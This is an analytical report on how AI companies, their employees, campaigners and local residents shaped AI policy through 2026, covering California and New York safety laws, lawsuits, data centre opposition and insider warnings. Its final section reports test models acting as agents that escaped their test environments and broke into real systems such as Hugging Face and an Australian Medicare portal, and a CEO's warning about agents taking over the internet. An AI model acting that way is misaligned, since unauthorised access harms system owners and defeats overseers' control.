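The companies had far more effect on the government when they warned it of a danger it already feared. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and reported them privately to the US government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates these conversations to the summer. He reports that Google took part to a lesser extent, and that the companies spoke to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and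 breaks codes, and to the renamed American AI institute.

The government asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but two unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said that all three had. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The public learned of the request only in December.

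On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they would move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. As recently as July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks on two other encryption methods, though neither attack affected any system in use.

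This is good evidence that builders can change official policy and their own norms without a public movement. Outsiders could not have campaigned about a weakness known only to the companies and the government. The episode resembles the physicists' secrecy over fission in 1940, and it was limited in a similar way. The physicists stopped publishing but went on to build the bomb, and the AI companies paused one line of research but kept developing more capable models.

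The builders also had a receptive audience in intelligence officials, who feared that China might steal the work. Restricting it served the officials' interests as well as the public's. In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Altman nevertheless said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

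According to the Reuters report, the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and a first look at significant findings. It is not clear whether these would be formal rules. If they were, officials could silence a critic by withdrawing a clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer.

### The right to warn

Some AI employees risked a great deal by voicing their worries. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, using information from a former employee, reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, had refused to sign. The report embarrassed OpenAI, which dropped the practice within days.

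The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to do four things:

1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.
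3. Support a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets.
4. Refrain from punishing employees who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter did not bind any company, but California legislators were already considering a bill that would protect some of these disclosures.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and pay for yearly audits. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The others were Encode, a youth-led campaign group, and Economic Security California Action, which wanted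 a public computing cluster.

Companies changed the bill before it reached the governor. In July 2024 Anthropic proposed amendments that would, among other changes, end penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm and remove a planned regulatory agency. Wiener accepted several of its proposals in August. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did investors and some prominent academics, who feared it would harm start-ups and freely available models.

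More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, many against their employers' position. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Hollywood actors also supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Insiders and outside campaigners had both pressed for the bill, but the builders were divided, and most of the largest companies opposed it.

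Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. In June 2025 they recommended more openness from developers, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and he expanded it to reflect their recommendations. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

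New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

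| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Who pressed for it or against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care before release | Yes | No | No | Campaign groups and expert outsiders for, most large companies against |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Campaign groups and Newsom's experts for, following some companies' practice |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Campaign groups and Newsom's experts for reporting, companies for more time |
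| Independent audits | Yearly | No | No | Campaign groups for, companies against |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | No | Employees, campaign groups and Newsom's experts for |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million | Companies for lower fines |

The employees' influence is clearest in the whistleblower rules. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, as the right-to-warn signers had requested. But SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections before their letter appeared, so the signers probably strengthened the provision rather than originated it. They also got less than they wanted, because SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves serious risks and covers reports to managers and public authorities, but not to the press.

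The effect of company lobbying is easiest to see in the provisions that legislators removed or weakened. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The maximum fine also fell. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on training computation could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the limit in SB 53. Campaign groups sustained the push for legislation after the veto of SB 1047, but companies had more influence over how demanding the final rules were.

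### Were the warnings marketing?

The charge that such warnings are marketing is strongest against the extinction statement. Meyer argued that the statement's vagueness suited the companies because it exaggerated the power of their technology "while avoiding any concrete actions" that might limit them. The linguist Emily Bender objected that it distracted from harms that companies were already causing. OpenAI's later conduct supports part of this criticism. Two weeks before he signed, Altman had suggested to the US Senate that a government agency should license powerful models. When California considered a much milder law in 2024, OpenAI opposed it and said that regulation should come from the federal government.

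The charge that the statement was marketing fits its other signers less well. Bengio had no product to sell, and Hinton had just given up his job at Google. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with this danger in time. The employees who supported SB 1047 against their employers, and those who asked for a right to warn, also had more to lose than to gain. The charge is therefore most persuasive when applied to executives who signed general statements and later resisted specific rules.

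There is also good evidence that companies shaped the rules to suit themselves. SB 53's main requirement is a published safety plan, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and other leading companies followed. It later hired Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group on regulating AI, as its first chief global affairs officer, though nothing suggests that this affected the group's advice.

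However, large companies usually capture regulation to burden smaller rivals, which these laws largely spare. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Many builders also wanted no state rules. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose such rules, and it chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first target. Builders who wanted regulation to hold back competitors would hardly have spent so much to defeat it. Their influence shows less in the two laws' existence than in their content, which requires little beyond what the leading companies had already promised.

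## Campaigns, lawsuits and local opposition aimed at AI

Outside critics of AI have had more success on narrow issues than with general safety laws. These issues were usually harms that had already happened or buildings that needed a permit. Few of the people involved were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Groups that protest for a pause in AI development have achieved much less.

| Effort | Main demand | Main means | Largest change |
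|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | No use by police | Audits, publicity, city bans | Three large companies ended or paused sales to US police in 2020 |
| Chatbots and children | Safer products, or none for minors | Parents' lawsuits, state laws | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s |
| Copyright | Consent and payment | Lawsuits by authors and publishers | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion |
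| Data centres | Fewer of them, elsewhere or at the owners' expense | Permits, moratoria, local votes | Developers cancelled projects worth tens of billions of dollars or more |
| Pause protests | A halt to training more powerful models | Demonstrations, blockades, hunger strikes | None that anyone has traced |

### Facial recognition

The campaign against facial recognition began with *Gender Shades* (2018), a study in which Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

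A 2019 follow-up by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini came close to a controlled comparison. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35% to 17% at IBM, from 21% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 35% to 4% at the Chinese company Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31% and 23%. The companies differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that publishing the results made the audited companies improve their products. Better accuracy also made the products easier to sell, which opponents of police surveillance did not want.

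Some of the auditors had ties to the industry. Gebru was at Microsoft's research division when the first audit appeared, and later helped lead an AI ethics team at Google. Raji had interned at an AI company. They knew the industry's methods well but did not build the systems they tested, so they are closest to expert outsiders.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to police use of facial recognition, however accurate it was. In 2018 it ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's system, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people in arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used too low a confidence setting for police work. Employees and AI researchers also asked Amazon to stop selling the system to the police, but in 2019 its shareholders overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to stop.

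City councils were more receptive. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and more than a dozen cities followed over the next two years, including Oakland and Boston. The bans are strongly linked to the campaigners, since civil liberties groups had promoted such laws. But most of the bans applied only to city agencies, and New Orleans partly reversed its ban in 2022 as crime rose.

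The companies acted in June 2020, within three weeks of George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police until a federal law governed it. The audits had been public for more than two years without producing a pause, so the mass protests over Floyd's death probably determined the timing, but the auditors and the ACLU had already made facial recognition an obvious thing for the companies to give up.

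None of the three companies gave up much. IBM earned little from the product, and Microsoft said it had not sold its own to American police departments. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green uses the term "ethics-washing" for companies that talk about ethics to deflect criticism and regulation without changing their conduct. The pauses were more than talk, but giving up so little is weak evidence that the companies had changed their minds.

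Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft's promise still stands because Congress has not passed the law the company asked for. IBM agreed in 2023 to build the British government a biometric system that would include face matching. American police bought from specialists such as Clearview AI, whose chief executive said in 2023 that police had run nearly a million searches on its system. The campaign had more effect on which companies supplied the police than on whether police used the technology.

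A lawsuit by one victim changed police practice more directly. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match. In 2024 the city settled his case and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on such a match alone.

### Chatbots and children

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played characters, including friends and romantic partners. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, arguing that its chatbot was a defective product, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of such conversations. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to rule that a chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. Other families also sued, and in January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle several of the cases, as did Google, which had licensed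 its technology and hired its founders.

By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, a change it announced on 29 October 2025. This went well beyond the warnings and separate teenage version it had introduced after Garcia sued. But the company faced more than lawsuits. In the two months before the announcement, federal regulators had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and parents had testified in the Senate. The day before it, two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The parents started this sequence, so the change is strongly linked to them, although the company may have been trying to act before a law forced it to.

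In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company announced parental controls a week later and introduced them within about a month. It may already have been planning them, but the lawsuit at least explains the timing of the announcement.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Newsom signed the law in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Parents and child safety groups won binding rules but not the ban some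 of them wanted. Campaigners for general AI safety laws had also won binding rules that fell short of what they sought.

Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits and the loss of younger users probably contributed, but its founders' departure for Google in 2024 had already weakened it. In December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and the company said the service would continue. If the sale goes ahead, the lawsuits will probably have helped bankrupt the company without taking its product off the market.

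Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The suits are too recent to have had any publicly visible effect. They could eventually matter more than the families' suits, because a state can seek a court order covering every user in the state and has less reason than a grieving family to settle privately.

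### Copyright and the $1.5 billion settlement

Authors and publishers object that AI companies trained their models on copyrighted work without permission or payment. The largest settlement came from a suit three authors brought against Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that the exception did not cover the more than seven million pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

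The part of the case that Anthropic lost exposed it, in theory, to damages of up to about $72 billion. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, and the law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

Anthropic had started to change how it obtained books before the authors sued, apparently because it feared lawsuits. In early 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. According to Alsup's ruling, it had become less keen on pirated copies for legal reasons. The settlement made piracy more expensive for everyone else, but it did not require Anthropic to get authors' consent for training.

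Other suits have produced licences. OpenAI has signed agreements with news publishers, including News Corp and the Associated Press, while still fighting *The New York Times* in court. In late 2025 the music companies Udio and Suno settled with some of the record labels suing them and agreed to build new models on licensed music. This is a clearer change in what companies build, although the old and new models do much the same job. By December 2026 American courts had not settled whether training a general-purpose model on copyrighted work requires permission, so the suits have so far mainly affected how companies acquire data and whom they pay.

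### Data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. A single data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, pollution, noise and tax breaks. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), Jamil Davis, an organiser in Florida, says that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door he knocked on. Mahoney traces much of this opposition to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

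The opposition spread quickly in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year and proposed moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. On 14 July Governor Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, which pauses state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" (very large) data centres for up to a year. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. Texas, a more conservative state, soon paused new connections to its grid and ordered an audit.

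Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some places adopted data centre moratoriums before anyone had proposed to build there. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed one until 2031 because of its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Minnesota.

In the November 2026 elections, voters in ten states considered about 40 local measures on data centres. Mahoney reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters overall rejected development. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they came disproportionately from places with organised opponents. A University of Massachusetts Amherst survey from August is a better guide to national opinion. Of the 1,000 people surveyed, 65% said they would oppose an AI data centre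 in their community, as did 52% of Republicans.

The effect on statewide races is less clear. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the Democrats who won the races for governor and US senator in Texas both campaigned for restrictions on data centers, one for a moratorium and the other for ending a sales tax exemption. Before the vote, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue decides elections.

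### Counting cancelled projects

Residents have stopped some data center construction, but estimates of how much vary widely. The energy news outlet Heatmap surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, also includes delays, and its second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, a climate company, counts projects that community opposition stopped (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

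| Source of count | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | Not given here |
| Heatmap | January–September | Cancelled after local opposition | Not given here | At least $260 billion |

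About half of Heatmap's total, or $130 billion, came from the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the same quarter at $64 billion, about half as much. The trend is also uncertain, because Data Center Watch's count fell between the first and second quarters. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap, 2026) argues that Heatmap's total is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment and the total leaves out some projects that state moratoria have stalled.

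Heatmap compares its total with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. The comparison does not mean that residents stopped a third of that spending, because a cancelled project might have spread its spending over many years, and its developer might have been a small company with no customer. Developers also propose more sites than they intend to use, and some cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of electricity or money.

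Heatmap finds that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation. To estimate how many of those cancellations the opposition caused, one would need to know how often similar projects fail without it. If *c* is the cancellation rate with opposition and *u* the rate without it, the share of cancellations due to opposition is

(*c* − *u*)/*c*.

If *c* is 50% and *u* is 30%, a figure invented for illustration, opposition would account for 40% of the cancellations, or about $104 billion of Heatmap's total if projects of all sizes behaved alike. If only 10% would have failed anyway, the share would be 80%. The formula would also overstate the effect of opposition if residents picked the weakest projects to fight, a problem that affects studies of campaigns against coal plants too. The link between opposition and cancellation is still strong where a council refused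 a permit or voters passed a ban, because the developer then had no legal way to build.

### The bill Congress chose to vote on

In September 2026, a few days after warnings from inside Anthropic alarmed many members of Congress, the House Republican leadership scheduled a vote on an AI-related bill about electricity prices. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found no sign that House leaders planned a broader effort, and the general AI safety bills did not advance. Gold (2026), in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*, reported that when reporters asked House Republicans about AI safety, some pointed to the electricity bill, which did not address it.

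A House committee had approved this bill 52–0 in June, before the insiders' warnings, so the warnings did not produce it. The bill would tell state regulators to consider making data centres and similar customers, instead of households, pay for the grid improvements those customers need. States would have a year to begin considering this and two years to finish, but could then decide to do nothing. The bill drew on a voluntary pledge that the White House had already persuaded more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others to sign.

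The House passed it 417–3 on 16 September. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that both lead sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, faced close races that autumn. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, told Roll Call that the bill usefully endorsed what states and towns were doing but would change little on its own. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) cites analysts who made a similar point, since many states were already adopting special tariffs for large users.

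On 30 September a Senate motion to take up the bill failed, with 57 votes in favour and 43 against, three short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted for it, but their leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make the payments compulsory. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that the bill was effectively stalled as senators left to campaign.

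Residents had therefore put their issue on the national agenda without winning a national rule, as Amenta and colleagues would expect of a protest movement. The near-unanimous House vote shows that members feared voters' anger about data centres, but the bill contained no costly restriction, so the vote does not show that they would have supported one.

### Protests for a pause

A few groups protest against advanced AI itself. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to stop training the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on AI that could outperform people, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

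Protests against AI companies have been small. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 to accuse the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Sixty British politicians later signed a letter making the same complaint, which suggests the protesters gained some attention in Parliament. But Google had released a safety report on the model before the protest. That September, hunger strikers outside Anthropic and DeepMind asked the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI, but neither company stopped. A few hundred people marched in London in February 2026. By comparison, about a million people gathered in New York in 1982 to support a nuclear freeze.

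The movement has gained better-known allies. On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly, whose guests included the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Representative Greg Casar won loud applause there for proposing a ban on AI systems too powerful for people to control. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) found enthusiasm at the event but no clear path to action.

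No rule, funding decision or company policy can yet be traced to the street protests. They might have a radical flank effect, making a safety law look moderate by comparison, but there is little evidence of this. Some politicians feel threatened by voters over data centres, but they have had no similar reason to fear a few hundred marchers.

### Why permits and victims helped

American courts generally require plaintiffs to show that the defendant has injured them or is about to. Megan Garcia, Robert Williams and authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded could all show this. Someone who fears that a model five years from now will kill millions has no comparable claim. The law can address such a danger only if legislators create a duty in advance, as SB 1047 would have done, and companies can lobby against that duty before anyone has been harmed.

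However, people who have been injured also need a suitable legal right. The writers who sued Anthropic had a strong claim over piracy, but Alsup rejected the broader claim, important to many writers, that nobody should train a model on their work without consent. Opponents of facial recognition had few rights to invoke outside states with privacy laws, and relied much more on city councils.

A company can normally release an AI model unless a law forbids it, but it cannot build a data centre until officials approve the site, the power connection and often the use of water. Opponents can block or delay construction by persuading just one of those officials, and they also vote in the elections that fill many of those offices. Their votes count equally whether they dislike the noise or fear superintelligence, so they do not have to agree about AI.

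These efforts may have succeeded because their demands were easier to meet. A company can exclude children or buy the books it uses and still pursue its main plans. The 2023 letter called for a pause in training, which would be a much larger concession and might also require Chinese competitors to agree. Residents might have done no better than PauseAI if they had asked Congress to halt AI development.

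### What is built, where and for whom

Most of these wins changed who could use a product, who supplied it or who got paid. Some also changed the product. The audits made face analysis more accurate, and the parents' lawsuits led to new safeguards in chatbots that adults use too. None of the wins clearly stopped companies from building more capable models.

Opposition to data centres is the most likely exception, because training such models takes enormous amounts of computing. So far the national totals suggest that construction has moved more than it has shrunk. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia as the busiest area. New York's order is also a plan for building on better terms. In the announcement reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, the governor promises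 a framework through which towns could gain millions from new development. Similarly, in the missile defence dispute of 1969, much of the opposition faded when the government moved the sites away from cities.

But moving is becoming harder. Vincent reports that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and lists local approval alongside power and fibre connections as a constraint on building. With so little spare capacity, a year's delay at one site can leave a company short of computing for that year, even if it eventually builds elsewhere. Towns are also copying one another's moratoria, which leaves fewer places to build. If that continues, people worried about their electricity bills could slow AI development more than those who have asked for a slowdown, though developers could still build abroad.

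## The warnings from inside AI companies in autumn 2026

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry called for AI to slow down, a demand that had drawn only a few hundred marchers in London that February. A researcher resigned publicly, colleagues who kept their jobs agreed with him, and within days the heads of the largest AI companies backed a slower pace. Journalists recorded the episode almost hour by hour, so readers can check which changes followed the warnings and which were already under way. But the warnings came soon after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers and shortly before a national election, and either could have led Congress or the companies to act without the warnings.

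| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their models and pause some evaluations |
| July | More than 1,300 AI company employees ask for ways to slow development |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Four company heads endorse slower development |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
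| 29 September | Senate talks on a safety bill are at a standstill |
| 9 October | OpenAI announces that it has fired three safety researchers |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |

### The break-ins of the summer

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models they were testing had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The models were working as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Both developers paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

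In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

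A break-in has a victim and a date, unlike a forecast of human extinction. Parents and authors who had already been harmed did better in court for a similar reason. But the public knows about most of these incidents because the companies disclosed them, so as evidence they are not entirely independent of the builders' warnings.

Many insiders were worried before Coxon resigned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the companies' pauses in training partly to this letter. On 6 September, two days before the resignation, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would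 "become commonplace". Meanwhile, on 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

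He gave up his Anthropic equity, Solender reported, while the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. His warning therefore went against his financial interest. The value of the equity he gave up is unknown, and after only four months he may have had much less to lose than a long-serving colleague.

The forecast was not new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Other researchers had also given warnings like Coxon's when they left AI companies. This time, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what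 people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He cited the summer's break-ins as part of his evidence.

The replies from Hubinger and Marks mattered because they were evidence about the danger, as silence would have been. In the hypothetical laboratory of ten builders described earlier, one warning and nine silences put the chance of danger at about 1.6%, while three warnings and seven silences put it at about 81% under the same assumptions. The real change should be much smaller, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks shared an employer and much of the same information, and Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon. But their replies did remove an easy objection to a lone resignation, that nobody who stayed agrees with the person who left.

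Some legislators were unmoved. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Wendy Wood, who worked on the river experiment with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, had suspected that surprise would not help a speaker whose message was too extreme for his listeners. The Democrat's reaction fits her suspicion, though a single anonymous reaction is not enough to confirm it.

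### Four company heads in nine hours

On Saturday 12 September, at 10 a.m. in Washington, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were now endorsing a slower pace for their own main products, whereas the one-sentence statement about extinction they signed in 2023 had not committed them to any action.

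Amodei warned in his essay that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His most specific promise was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops, so they could monitor safety practices. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought a treaty against obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach with authoritarian governments, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be among the hardest.

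He also said the democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. No outsider can measure that lead precisely, so a company could claim to be following this limit at almost any speed.

It is uncertain how much Coxon's resignation influenced Amodei's essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation, and noted that Amodei discussed the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", as quoted by Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. He had a reason to present the essay as his own considered judgement, but the employees' letter and Pachocki's statement show that the idea was already circulating among builders. The resignation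 probably had more effect on when the company heads spoke than on what they believed.

Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Nolan had reported three days earlier that the company's timetable was already slipping towards the following year, so the commitment may have involved less sacrifice than it appeared to.

Critics suspected that the warnings were self-interested. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for an end to openly available models and for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election ploy. His test is fair, since a builder who directs the work can slow it without a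 law, but it is hard to apply because none of the four had said what pace would be too fast.

### What the polls can show

Pollsters found widespread worry about AI in September, but little evidence that the warnings had caused it. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March.

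Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two polls is larger than the margin for either one. If August's poll was equally precise, the margin for the change is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The true change could therefore have been anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Even if the rise were real, it would be unclear whether people were reacting to Coxon, the company heads or news of the break-ins.

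The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. The break-ins, the resignation and the executives' statements came between the two polls, so they seem to have had little effect on this opinion. But people can become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their minds about AI's effect on their daily lives, and Quinnipiac's question would not measure that.

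YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A three-year comparison can't isolate the effect of one month. But it suggests that a fear liberals and conservatives once shared about equally is now more common among liberals, which could make it harder to pass a law with votes from both parties.

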